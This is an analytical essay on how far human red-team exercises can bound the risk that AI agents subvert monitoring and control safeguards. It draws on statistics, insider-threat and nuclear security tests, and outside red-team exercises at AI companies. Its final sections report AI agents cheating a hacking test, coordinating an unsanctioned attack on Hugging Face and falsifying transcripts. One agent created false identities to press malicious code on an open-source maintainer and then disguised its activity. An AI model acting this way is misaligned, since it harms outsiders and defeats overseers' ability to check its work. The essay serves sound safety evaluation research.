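With any higher h, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper bound and gives 5% here. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests of AI models. For example, if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. That may be low enough for a common and minor harm, but the test could easily miss a rare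 one. At a true rate of one in a thousand, 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answer 59% of the time.

A bound of 5% is not reassuring when success means a catastrophe, particularly if the AI can try more than once. The bound also applies only to h, so it covers only attackers like the ones who took part. Kaur illustrates the general problem with an extreme case in which all the harm lies in a region that the test almost never samples but real use samples constantly. A perfect test record would then be compatible with almost any rate of harm in use. An evaluator therefore needs an assumption that links the test to real use, and in a control evaluation that assumption is the capability requirement. More attempts can't replace it, because even ten thousand failures by mediocre attackers would give a precise estimate only for mediocre attackers.

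The calculation also wrongly assumed that one team's 60 attempts were independent. The same people bring the same training and blind spots to every attempt. If none of them knows about a certain kind of flaw, all 60 attempts will miss it, and the later failures add no evidence about that flaw beyond the first. The team also chooses each attempt based on the previous ones. For this reason, Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each shaped by the last, as a single trial. For a second trial, a different person would have to start from the beginning without knowing anything the first one learned.

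Statisticians roughly correct for attempts that resemble each other by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same group, from 0 for unrelated attempts to 1 for identical ones. If one team makes all 60 attempts and ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 6.9 and the 60 attempts count as about nine independent ones. The upper bound for teams of that kind then rises from 5% to between 15% and 30%, depending on how the analyst models the correlation. If ρ is 1, the 60 attempts count as one, and the bound is 95%.

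This creates a conflict within the upper-bound view. The team is supposed to be stronger than the AI partly because it can learn from failed attempts, but a team that learns between attempts has run one long campaign rather than several independent ones. Running many independent campaigns, each with full access and several weeks to work, would solve the problem, but few developers would pay for them.

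Kaur's framework offers a partial way out, because a single campaign can be strong evidence if it would very probably have exposed a bad safeguard. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against a bad safeguard, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the safeguard is bad by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, this ratio is one ninth, so an evaluator who began at even odds would put the chance of a bad safeguard at 10%. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, it is two thirds, and the same evaluator would put the chance at 40%. The team is equally good at breaking bad safeguards in both cases, but in the second it also breaks most acceptable ones, so its failure is due more to bad luck than to the quality of the safeguard.

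To use this formula, somebody has to measure q₁. Kaur, who writes about tests of models, proposes trying the procedure on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. She says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. The equivalent for a safeguard would be to plant a serious flaw without telling the team and see whether they find it. Developers could do this today, and it would make a later failure by the same team much more informative. But a person has to plant the flaw, so the check measures only how well the team finds flaws that people know about. The measured q₁ would be too high for a system that might find flaws no person has thought of.

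A control evaluation that runs in rounds ends when the red team has no acceptable proposal left, so the last result is always a red-team failure, however good or bad the safeguard is. A safeguard with an h of 5% has a 4.6% chance of surviving 60 independent attempts. If the blue team redesigns it after each defeat without really improving it, the chance that at least one of ten versions survives is 38%. This case is pessimistic because blue teams usually do improve their designs, but the final version's clean record still deserves less weight than if it had been the only version tested. Using a new red team for the last round would help.

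*Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes a broader objection. It argues that even several cycles of training a model to behave and then red-teaming it can't provide dependable safety guarantees, because predicting the remaining failures requires assumptions about how errors are distributed, and that distribution stays unknown. The argument concerns people who prompt a model into harmful behaviour, but it also applies to control, since nobody knows how many working attacks the red team missed. It seems right as an objection to guarantees. But a safety case requires less than a guarantee, and if a team with a good record of finding planted flaws failed to break a safeguard, that would still be a reason to think the safeguard better than one nobody had attacked.

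### The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside researchers working inside an AI company are probably the closest anyone has come to a strong team with every advantage. There were two such exercises in 2026, and the researchers found faults each time.

David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal AI agents. METR says he had substantial access to systems and information, and that staff were available to answer questions throughout. Rein wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some of METR's staff received a redacted version. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. None of them severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

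Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model over time, probably within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack. The reassuring part of METR's account depends heavily on the agents being weak. As of early March, they knew little about how the company's monitoring might work and were barely better than chance at telling good attack plans from bad ones, while a human researcher got about 90% right on a small sample. Rein added that much of his confidence in the system depended on the agents not knowing its details.

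This is close to the evidence that Balesni and colleagues didn't know how to obtain in 2024, a direct comparison of people and models at subverting control measures. The comparison is small, with 32 ideas to sort and one person who judged 12 of them, and a model could do badly on purpose to look harmless. Still, it supports the claim that h was above a at Anthropic early in 2026. The upper-bound argument also requires the human to fail, which didn't happen here. If h is higher than a, the AI's chance of success is at most h, but that limit is close to 100% where a person succeeds reliably. The grounds for thinking the agents' chance was much lower came from testing them directly.

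The two researchers from METR and Redwood Research also had three weeks at OpenAI. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), they were escorted on the premises and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed there. They found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents.

Rein and Kaufman limited their conclusions to the system as it existed on and before July 21, the day the exercise began, and did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was then making. OpenAI has told METR that it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR says it has not evaluated this claim. The researchers also lacked the access to check whether any agent had used one of the gaps. They asked whether agents could subvert the monitoring *in principle*, so they established that subversion is possible but not how often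 a given agent would succeed.

Outsiders can't examine the evidence in detail. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR agreed in advance to publish only a brief, high-level account, and OpenAI could redact whatever it judged confidential or sensitive. METR endorses each finding it published, but it had no right to describe what OpenAI removed. There are good reasons to keep successful attacks private, but the same terms would be a bigger problem if a red team reported that it had failed. A reader who wanted to treat that failure as an upper bound on what an AI could do would need to know what the team tried, for how long, and what it was not allowed to touch.

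Neither exercise could have produced an upper bound by finding faults, however many it found. A success raises the estimate of h. Repairing the fault changes the safeguard, and nobody has yet measured h for the new version. After 20 faults are repaired, there could be none left or 100, and Rein suspected at the end of his three weeks at Anthropic that there were more. A few discoveries are also weak evidence that a system is unusually weak, because a skilled person with the source code and three weeks would probably find something wrong with almost any large piece of software. In Kaur's terms, q₁ and q₀ are both high. An upper bound would require a team at least as capable as the AI to attack the repaired system, with the same access, and fail.

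## The view that these exercises find faults and train defenders but measure nothing about AI

A mock attack can be worth running even if nobody knows how the attackers compare with the real adversary. If a bank pays someone to break into a branch and they get in through a back door that doesn't lock, the bank should fix the door, whether or not burglars are cleverer than the person it hired. The staff on duty also get practice, and may discover that none of them knew whom to call.

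Some people think these exercises find faults and train defenders but measure nothing about AI. METR's researchers found gaps in the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, and those gaps were worth closing whether or not any current agent could have used them. A developer who wants only a list of gaps doesn't need to know whether the human team's chance of success, h, is higher or lower than the AI's chance, a. But that developer can't then use the exercise to claim anything about how likely an AI is to get through.

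The view still claims that mock attacks find real faults and make defenders better, and evidence can support or undermine both claims. Security researchers have staged attacks by malicious employees and armed intruders for decades. Their record supports the first claim better than the second, because practice against an opponent unlike the real one can teach defenders to look in the wrong place.

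### Employees who played thieves

MITRE's experiment with 61 employees came out of its work on Elicit, a prototype system for spotting people who misuse legitimate access. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) describes the system. Thieves with legitimate access often break no rules on the computer, so software that looks for rule-breaking misses them. The experimenters wanted to know what else might reveal them.

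Caputo and colleagues needed honest participants to compare with the thieves. Telling people not to behave maliciously would have revealed the purpose of the study, so the researchers recruited everyone under a cover story about testing software against keystroke logging. The person who ran the sessions didn't know the purpose either. Afterwards, the researchers dropped a few people who had guessed it and a few who hadn't done the task properly.

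The staged thieves handed over 375 megabytes on average, compared with 69 for the honest participants. The thieves ran more searches, kept whole documents and delivered most of what they found, while the honest participants gathered less and organised it. The thieves also split the work into more sessions and took indirect routes to information, which Caputo and colleagues interpreted as attempts to avoid the monitoring. They advised security staff to watch for this "grab and go" pattern.

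The experiment also exposed faults in the monitoring. The software couldn't record some of what people did inside applications, such as searching within a web page. It also mixed users' actions with events the machine had generated, which the researchers had to filter out by hand. These faults exist regardless of what real thieves are like, and a company could fix them right away.

The advice about "grab and go" is less well supported, because it assumes that employees with ten hours over a week behave like thieves who may have years. A patient thief might take one document a month, and security staff who had learned to look for large hauls would then be worse prepared than the experiment suggested. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that designs like theirs have such limits. They also say that it took a lot of effort and repetition to make participants understand how important their roles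 were, and that the separate study laptop kept the researchers from seeing how people mix a task like this with their normal work.

MITRE's 2021 experiment dealt with the laptop problem by using a live corporate network. According to MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), 150 employees searched for sensitive internal information, collected it and sent it out of the network. One group was told that sending it out was part of their everyday job supporting a government customer, and another was told to send it to a competitor. A third group had the same malicious instructions and deep expertise in cyber attack and defence. Sensors recorded everyone during the week of the task and the weeks before and after, producing more than ten terabytes of data.

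The researchers found that three common approaches did not help to detect insider risk: anomaly detection (which looks for unusual behaviour), data-loss prevention software, and frameworks built for outside attackers. A company that relies on those tools would want to know this, but to judge how serious the weakness is, it has to assume something about real thieves. It would naturally reason that tools which can't pick out amateurs will do no better against professionals, which is the lower-bound reading again. Even someone who wants only a list of faults relies on that reading when deciding which fault to fix first.

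### Attacks planted in real data

Anomaly detection did much better in a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues used records of about 5,500 people at a company they couldn't name, with roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. A red team led by CERT, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote scenarios based on known insider attacks and added made-up malicious actions to the records of real employees whose normal work fit the scenario. The researchers received an answer key only after submitting their results.

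In the main scenario, three colleagues plotted to steal intellectual property and start their own company. The September 2012 data contained 13 of these altered users, with malicious activity on 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). The October data contained six, with malicious activity on 44 user-days. The researchers ran 484 experiments on the two months of data.

They scored each method mainly by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen malicious user-day above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. One anomaly detector scored 0.970 in September and 0.979 in October. But fewer than one in a thousand user-days were malicious, and in September only two of the detector's 50 most suspicious user-days were among them. An analyst would have had to go through the top 5,000 to find 72 of that month's 98 malicious user-days.

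The result probably differs from MITRE's in large part because the thieves were compared with a different group. In the DARPA project, a detector had to pick out thieves from thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs. In MITRE's experiment, the honest group was doing the same unusual task as the thieves, so a detector could notice the unusual activity and still be unable to tell who meant harm. Both tests are reasonable, but a company that had run only one would have been misled about anomaly detection.

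Mock attacks can also make a sound safeguard look faulty. In the DARPA project, a detector that monitored only web use scored 0.48 in September and 0.51 in October, no better than guessing. Senator and colleagues had expected this because the invented thieves did little on the web, and they warn that "the metrics are only as perceptive as the ground truth they employ". A company that used these scores to choose detectors might have discarded the one that would catch a real thief who used the web.

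*Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, the follow-up by Young, Memory and colleagues, covered eight months and 13 scenarios, which the red team inserted 27 times with variations. The researchers combined many detectors into a single ranking, using the same method every month. The ranking's score ranged from a low of 0.72 in November 2012 to a high of 0.90 in January 2013. The company was the same throughout, so much of the variation probably came from the choice of scenarios, although ordinary activity also changes from month to month. Young and colleagues don't claim that the 13 scenarios cover everything a real insider might do.

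Their precautions are a good model for AI tests in one respect. The people who built the detectors didn't study the scenarios in advance, so they couldn't tune their methods to them. The red team also lacked detailed technical knowledge of the detectors, so it couldn't favour or frustrate a particular method. But this made the invented insiders less informed than some real ones. A score from an uninformed red team is weak evidence about an AI agent that has read the monitor's source code, though using a fully briefed red team may give too pessimistic a score for an agent that knows nothing about the monitor.

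Researchers plant attacks because real ones are hard to obtain. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of the field, lists only one real-world dataset. Planted attacks also come with labels, since the red team knows exactly which actions it added. The labels for everybody else are less certain. Senator and colleagues treated all the company's own activity as legitimate, because malicious insiders there were rare. If one of the 5,500 employees really was stealing, detecting the theft would have counted as a false alarm.

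The same thing can happen in AI tests. A developer who mixes staged attacks into logs of ordinary agent activity knows which entries are staged, but usually has to assume that the rest are harmless. That assumption becomes less safe as agents misbehave more often. It would be sensible to have people review a monitor's apparent false alarms before scoring it, particularly those it rated more suspicious than the staged attacks.

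Competitions let the players decide how to misbehave. For *TWOS* (2017), researchers put 24 students into six teams that played rival companies for five days, with rewards for both normal and malicious behaviour. They recorded 320 hours of activity, including 18 hours from masqueraders, who use somebody else's account. In *The Wolf of SUTD (TWOS)*, Harilal, Toffalini and colleagues (2018) also count "at least two" instances of traitors, who misuse their own access.

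Two traitors are far too few to measure a detection rate, since a detector that caught both might still miss most others. *Chimera* (2025), a paper on simulating insiders with AI agents, lists the dataset among those with limited realism. The competition was better at producing unexpected behaviour. To get ahead, students tried denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, and found ways to disguise what they were doing. That would be more useful for finding faults than 18 hours of expected behaviour.

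In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014) took the opposite approach and scripted everything. They wrote their test cases as episodes of a fictional crime series, then chose real users whose jobs and habits suited the characters and blended the fictional activity into those users' records. They counted each performance of an episode by a different cast, or by the same cast in a different period, as a separate test case. This makes it easy to test whether a detector works for different people in different months, but repeating a script with more casts can't reveal a weakness that no writer thought of.

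### Staged insiders and convicted ones

Comparing staged insiders with convicted ones on the same measures would show how much defenders can learn from the staged ones. No such study seems to exist, and the closest work covers only one group or the other.

*Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure* (Martlew, Ball and colleagues, 2025) studied how staged insiders talk. Teams played a four-part workplace game about solving crimes. After the first part, the researchers approached one randomly chosen person from each of nine teams and offered an extra £20 for secretly passing on information. When the game ended, everyone heard that there had been a security breach and was interviewed by a serving or former police investigator. The investigators didn't know who the insiders were, and the insiders had an incentive to deceive them.

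In the 54 interviews, the word "I" made up 9.1% of what the insiders said and 5.3% of what the others said. Negative emotion words were also more common among insiders, at 0.77% against 0.44%. The researchers combined these two measures with a third, words about thinking, into an index they hope will help organisations detect insiders.

The problem with this reading is that the insiders said "I" about twice as often as the others even when describing the first part of the game, which they had played before anyone recruited them. So the difference can't come from what they did in that part. It may reflect the strain of hiding something in an interview, or the nine insiders may have differed from the rest by chance. Martlew and colleagues urge caution about using the index in real organisations, partly because disgruntled employees who have done nothing wrong might talk in the same way.

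Staged insiders also probably differ most from real ones in how disgruntled they are. *Malicious Insiders* compared 30 malicious insiders, drawn from US convictions, with 30 benign ones. Avoidant and antisocial personality and disruptive mood distinguished the malicious group, and people who were both narcissistic and disgruntled tended to attack. Assigning roles at random spreads such traits evenly, on average, between thieves and honest participants. This lets an experimenter isolate the effect of the role, but it removes whatever makes certain people become thieves. Convicted insiders are an imperfect standard too, since all of them were caught.

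An organisation should be wary of training its staff to recognise the habits of people paid £20 to act as spies. It can be much more confident in a finding that its software failed to record something, because anyone can check the software.

### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

US nuclear power plants have run mock armed attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, for much longer than AI companies have run red teams. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees commercial reactors, must hold them at each plant at least once every three years. Its rules describe the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, known as the design basis threat. The public version includes well-trained, armed attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an insider, but the details are secret.

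The mock attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy enough equipment that its loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Laser equipment stands in for live ammunition. If the attackers succeed, the NRC expects the plant to promptly correct the weakness or compensate for it. This fits the fault-finding view well, but the exercise also has a standard to pass, because the NRC sets the attackers' strength in advance. A pass means that the guards held off that adversary on that day. It doesn't measure how often a stronger or more inventive group would succeed, or how likely an attack is.

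AI developers could borrow the idea of a written description of the adversary. They might specify, for instance, that an agent has read the monitor's code, can make 50 attempts before anyone reacts, and has help from one other agent. People could then argue about whether the specification was strong enough, which is easier than arguing about whether a red team was good. But AI developers have a much shorter history to work from than nuclear regulators, who can look at how armed groups have behaved, and the AI adversary changes with every new model.

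A dispute about independence began in 2004, when the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the company would in effect be testing itself. The NRC answered that its own staff designed the exercises and judged the results, and Wackenhut managed its attackers and guards separately.

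The NRC's answer deals with biased scoring better than with weak effort from the attackers. An inspector can see whether the attackers reached their target, but can't easily see whether they would have tried harder against a competitor's guards. A half-hearted attack exposes fewer faults and gives the guards worse practice, as well as producing a flattering score. But former guards know where guards get careless, so some overlap between the two professions probably makes the attackers better.

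AI companies face the same trade-off. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, found that the same individuals or units often did both red-team and blue-team work. One interviewee planned the tests, ran them, wrote the report and suggested the improvements. This arrangement is efficient for fixing faults, because nobody has to persuade a separate department, but it is a poor way to produce a number that outsiders should trust.

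The clearest case of an unreliable score comes from Y-12, a complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Department of Energy keeps highly enriched uranium. In June 2003 its guards took part in a test with four attack scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two, but they won all four. The site manager was suspicious and asked for an inquiry. In January 2004 the department's inspector general reported that two of the guards had been allowed to see the simulations shortly before the test, and called the results tainted and unreliable.

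The guards' four wins out of four would have looked reassuring if nobody had checked. Some of the guards knew the attack plan, which also ruined the test as a search for faults. The simulations had predicted at least two defeats, and an honest test might have shown where the defence was weak. The guards did get some practice, but knowing the plan made it less realistic.

Defenders can have an unfair advantage even if nobody leaks the plans to them. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nuclear power plants had used more guards in these exercises than on a normal day. In an AI test, the equivalent would be a monitor that developers had tuned on the red team's earlier attacks, or human reviewers who know that this week's logs contain a test. An evaluator who publishes a score should therefore also publish what the blue team knew and when,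 just as Young and colleagues described which people had been kept unaware of which facts.

### Why a list of faults is not enough for a deployment decision

One argument is that the mistake lies in scoring the exercises. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security writers who held that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible vulnerabilities. Y-12 is consistent with that worry. People have more reason to avoid a defeat when they expect to be judged on it than when they expect only a list of repairs. A developer that wants honest results might do well to keep its regular exercises from affecting bonuses or launch dates.

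But somebody still has to decide whether to deploy the system. Two companies' red teams might each find five faults, all of which the companies repair. One company's safeguards might then stop nearly every attack and the other's only half. A regulator couldn't tell which system is safer by comparing the lists of faults, since both have five. A company that refuses to estimate the remaining risk and deploys anyway is treating that risk as acceptable without giving a reason.

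This is close to what Feffer and colleagues mean by "security theater", a show of security that reassures people without protecting them much. They studied six exercises on generative AI, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They object to presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern when nobody has said what it is supposed to find or what result would count as bad. They don't object to red-teaming itself, and think companies may use it effectively in private. The exercises they studied mostly looked for harmful output, but the criticism applies to control as well.

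The six exercises differed so much that the label "red-teaming" guarantees little about how a test was run or reported. Some had one round and others several. Testers with limited time sometimes kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the findings. Yet the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times without specifying who should take part, what they should look for or what should happen afterwards.

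Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers. Before the exercise, organisers should say what threat they are testing for and what level of risk they would accept. For the exercise itself, they should say whether the team's resources match the adversary's. Afterwards, they should say how they will check that a repair works and who is responsible for it. Several of these questions are relevant even to someone who wants only to find faults, but asking what level of risk is acceptable makes sense only if somebody intends to estimate the risk.

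A fault list can sometimes support a rough estimate. Suppose that two teams search the same safeguard separately. Team A finds ten faults and Team B finds eight, and four of the faults are on both lists. Team B found four of Team A's ten, or 40%. If it was equally likely to find any fault, its eight should be about 40% of all the faults there are:

total faults ≈ (10 × 8) / 4 = 20

Together the teams found 14 different faults, so about six remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It tends to give too low an answer when some faults are much easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones and their lists overlap more. If the teams had found seven faults in common, they would have found 11 in all, and the formula would also give a total of about 11, implying that almost none remain. A safeguard with many obscure flaws could easily produce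 that result. The method also can't count faults that neither team would ever find.

Even an accurate count of faults isn't an estimate of risk, because some faults are harmless in practice and a single serious one may be enough for a catastrophe. Risk also depends on how likely the AI is to find and use each fault, and developers can measure part of this directly. They can leave a known fault open in an isolated copy of the system, instruct the model to attack, and see how often it succeeds, first without help and then with the fault pointed out. A model that succeeds only with help is limited by its ability to find faults, and one that fails even with help can't yet exploit this fault, provided that it was trying.

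## The view that people are the wrong kind of adversary

Two human teams can miss the same fault because no person would think to look for it, and then neither team's list gives any sign of it. Some people see this as a general problem with human stand-ins, because an AI may do kinds of things that no person would. If so, a red team might be much better than an AI at getting past one safeguard and much worse at getting past another.

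The arguments closest to this view are mostly about security. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI* that AI workers combine two familiar difficulties. They need broad access to a company's systems, as employees do, and they outnumber the people defending those systems, as a website's users do. *I’m Sorry Dave* refers to "profound differences" between humans and AI, though it expects some methods of managing human insiders to carry over. Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems, takes nearly the opposite position in *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk*. It calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, since AI models and human insiders both have privileged access and can leak, steal or sabotage.

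Apollo describes the harm and Shlegeris describes the difficulty of preventing it, so they can both be right. If an account has no permission to open a file, it hardly matters whether a person or a model is using it, and results from a human test of that restriction should apply well to models. The kind of adversary matters much more when a safeguard depends on somebody noticing suspicious behavior, because people and models may look suspicious in different ways. Shlegeris guesses that AI engineers will need such wide access that fixed, automated restrictions can't protect everything they touch. If so, results from human tests will apply poorly to models for many of the safeguards that matter.

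### How the differences distort a test

A company can run many copies of one model, and those copies have more in common than any group of employees. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* describes a scenario with 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI programmer, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Such copies could make more attempts than people could, and they might also cooperate more easily. Human conspirators have to find each other, and anyone they approach might report them. That risk is part of why companies require a second person to approve sensitive steps.

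Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful change 5% of the time. Two reviewers with independent errors will both approve it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and makes all the same errors, both will approve it 5% of the time, which is 20 times as often. The rate could be higher still if both are copies of the agent that wrote the change and are willing to help it. A few people attacking from outside the review process can't reveal this weakness, so their tests make the safeguard look better than it is. Organisers could partly fix this by letting the red team play some of the reviewers.

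In other respects, copies of a model are easier to catch than people. Two human attackers can plan over lunch and leave no trace on the company's computers, but agents mostly have to communicate through systems the company can record. An exercise that lets the attackers talk in private therefore makes monitoring look worse than it would be against copies. Developers can also often read a model's reasoning, and they can rerun the model in another situation to see what it does, which nobody can do with an employee.

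Shlegeris points out that human insiders have little chance to practise against a company's security, because a company that catches them can fire them or have them arrested. Developers can't imprison a model, and although they can shut it down or retrain it, it isn't clear how far that prospect would deter it. Red team members resemble the AI more than a thief in this respect, since they have permission to attack and nothing to fear from failure. A company's record of real insider crime is misleading evidence, because a low rate may owe a lot to the fear of prison. A company that expected the same rate from its AI agents would overrate its safeguards. Models also don't get tired, so an exercise that stops when the attackers go home makes any safeguard that persistence could wear down look stronger than it is.

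An AI has read more about computer security than any person could, but a well-briefed red team may know more about the company's own monitoring. Testing with a human red team makes a safeguard look better than it is where the AI has the advantage, and worse than it is where the people do.

Human and AI insiders may also turn bad at different times. According to *I'm Sorry Dave*, most known human insiders become active only after joining the organisation, and deliberate infiltration is less common. A model could acquire unintended goals in training, before it is deployed. Software that looks for changes in an insider's behaviour would then have no honest period for comparison. Martlew and colleagues recruited players as insiders partway through a workplace game, so those players did have an honest period. Tests with staged insiders like these overstate how well the software would work against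 a model that was misaligned from the start.

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) deals with errors rather than attacks. Institutions have learned over time to guard against the errors people tend to make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people slip up after too long on one task, and hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on before surgery. Human errors also cluster, so a person who gets one calculus question wrong will often admit to not knowing the answers to others. Language models in early 2025 made mistakes at seemingly random points, and were as confident in them as in their correct answers. Schneier and Sanders suggest researching how to make models err more like people and how to build new checks for the errors models do make.

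Models have improved a lot since then, but the same unevenness could still matter in an attack. An agent might carry out the hard parts of a plan perfectly and then give itself away with a blunder no professional would make. A human team that avoids such blunders makes the safeguard look worse than it is. But an agent might also do damage by mistake somewhere no sensible attacker would go, and a human team wouldn't test the defences there.

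### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Two incidents in July 2026 provide evidence of how AI systems misbehave when no one has told them to. One began when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them had made contact through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of these were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

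The agents' main aim was to pass the test. The test's makers estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken in the way the instructions require, and agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat. They hoped material at Hugging Face would help them understand the scoring. They already had what they needed for a perfect score, but they expected a further check that OpenAI wasn't using.

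The agents organised themselves quickly, and 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, around a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed rules about who owned a task and who could veto a risky step, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted under another's name. The rules didn't always work. One agent went ahead with a proposal after giving the others about 40 seconds to veto it and getting no reply.

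Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their task budgets and asked them to run experiments that could end their own runs but would give the others useful information. One agent agreed even though it had a very large budget left, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR noticed no agents free-riding on the work of others.

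METR found that the agents often planned how to get past automated checks, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications. But it found only rare and weak signs of them trying to hide from people. The agents wrote their plans on a system that OpenAI's staff could read. Agents' heavy use of that system had caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI replaced the system two days later, which erased an earlier board, but agents had set up new ones by July 8.

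Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts, though these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. METR found that between three and six agents considered reporting the misconduct to a human, but none did.

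A human red team would be unlikely to attack like this, because somebody told to play a misaligned AI would probably assume the whole point was to keep people from noticing. Hundreds of agents discussed their plans on the company's own server for days. If a red team had proposed this, the blue team could reasonably have objected that no competent attacker would do it. An exercise with human attackers would probably have left this kind of attack untested and so made OpenAI's safeguards look better than they were. It could also have made a working monitor look worse than it was, since a monitor that misses a careful person might easily catch agents that write down what they are doing.

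That helps only if a monitor is running and somebody responds to it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that several incidents from last summer had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." Human attackers who assume they are being watched and concentrate on staying hidden may never discover that nobody is monitoring them.

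The self-sacrifice is less foreign to people. Professional cyclists exhaust themselves so that a teammate can win. Unpaid strangers seldom do this for each other within hours of meeting, but organisers could tell some members of a red team to give up their own chances to help the others. People can imitate much of what the agents did now that they have read about it. The incident is stronger evidence that red teams fail to predict how AI systems will act than that they can't imitate it.

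METR's investigation was limited. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well the safeguards worked. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. METR couldn't pursue this, so it isn't safe to assume that copies of every model would work together.

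The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR can't rule out that it deliberately misled the investigators. They could trace and check the records behind the number of agents on the board. But the finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people depends much more on Sol's reading, and Sol might have been inclined to excuse the agents.

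### Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

The other July incident was smaller, and a person might have acted in much the same way. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left for them.

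In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

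Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

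People do most of this too. False identities that vouch for each other are an old confidence trick, and a red team with permission to deceive people would surely think of it. A human stand-in would therefore have been a fair test of how well the maintainer could resist, depending on how persuasive the person was compared with the model.

The agent's choice of victim was stranger. It seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task, according to the parts of AISI's technical report quoted by Willison (2026). The episode's timeline covers 34.5 hours. A professional tester would normally agree on the targets beforehand and check that this was the right project before spending that long on it. Human testers would have concentrated on the challenge itself and left outsiders alone, so the arrangements for protecting outsiders would have looked better than they were.

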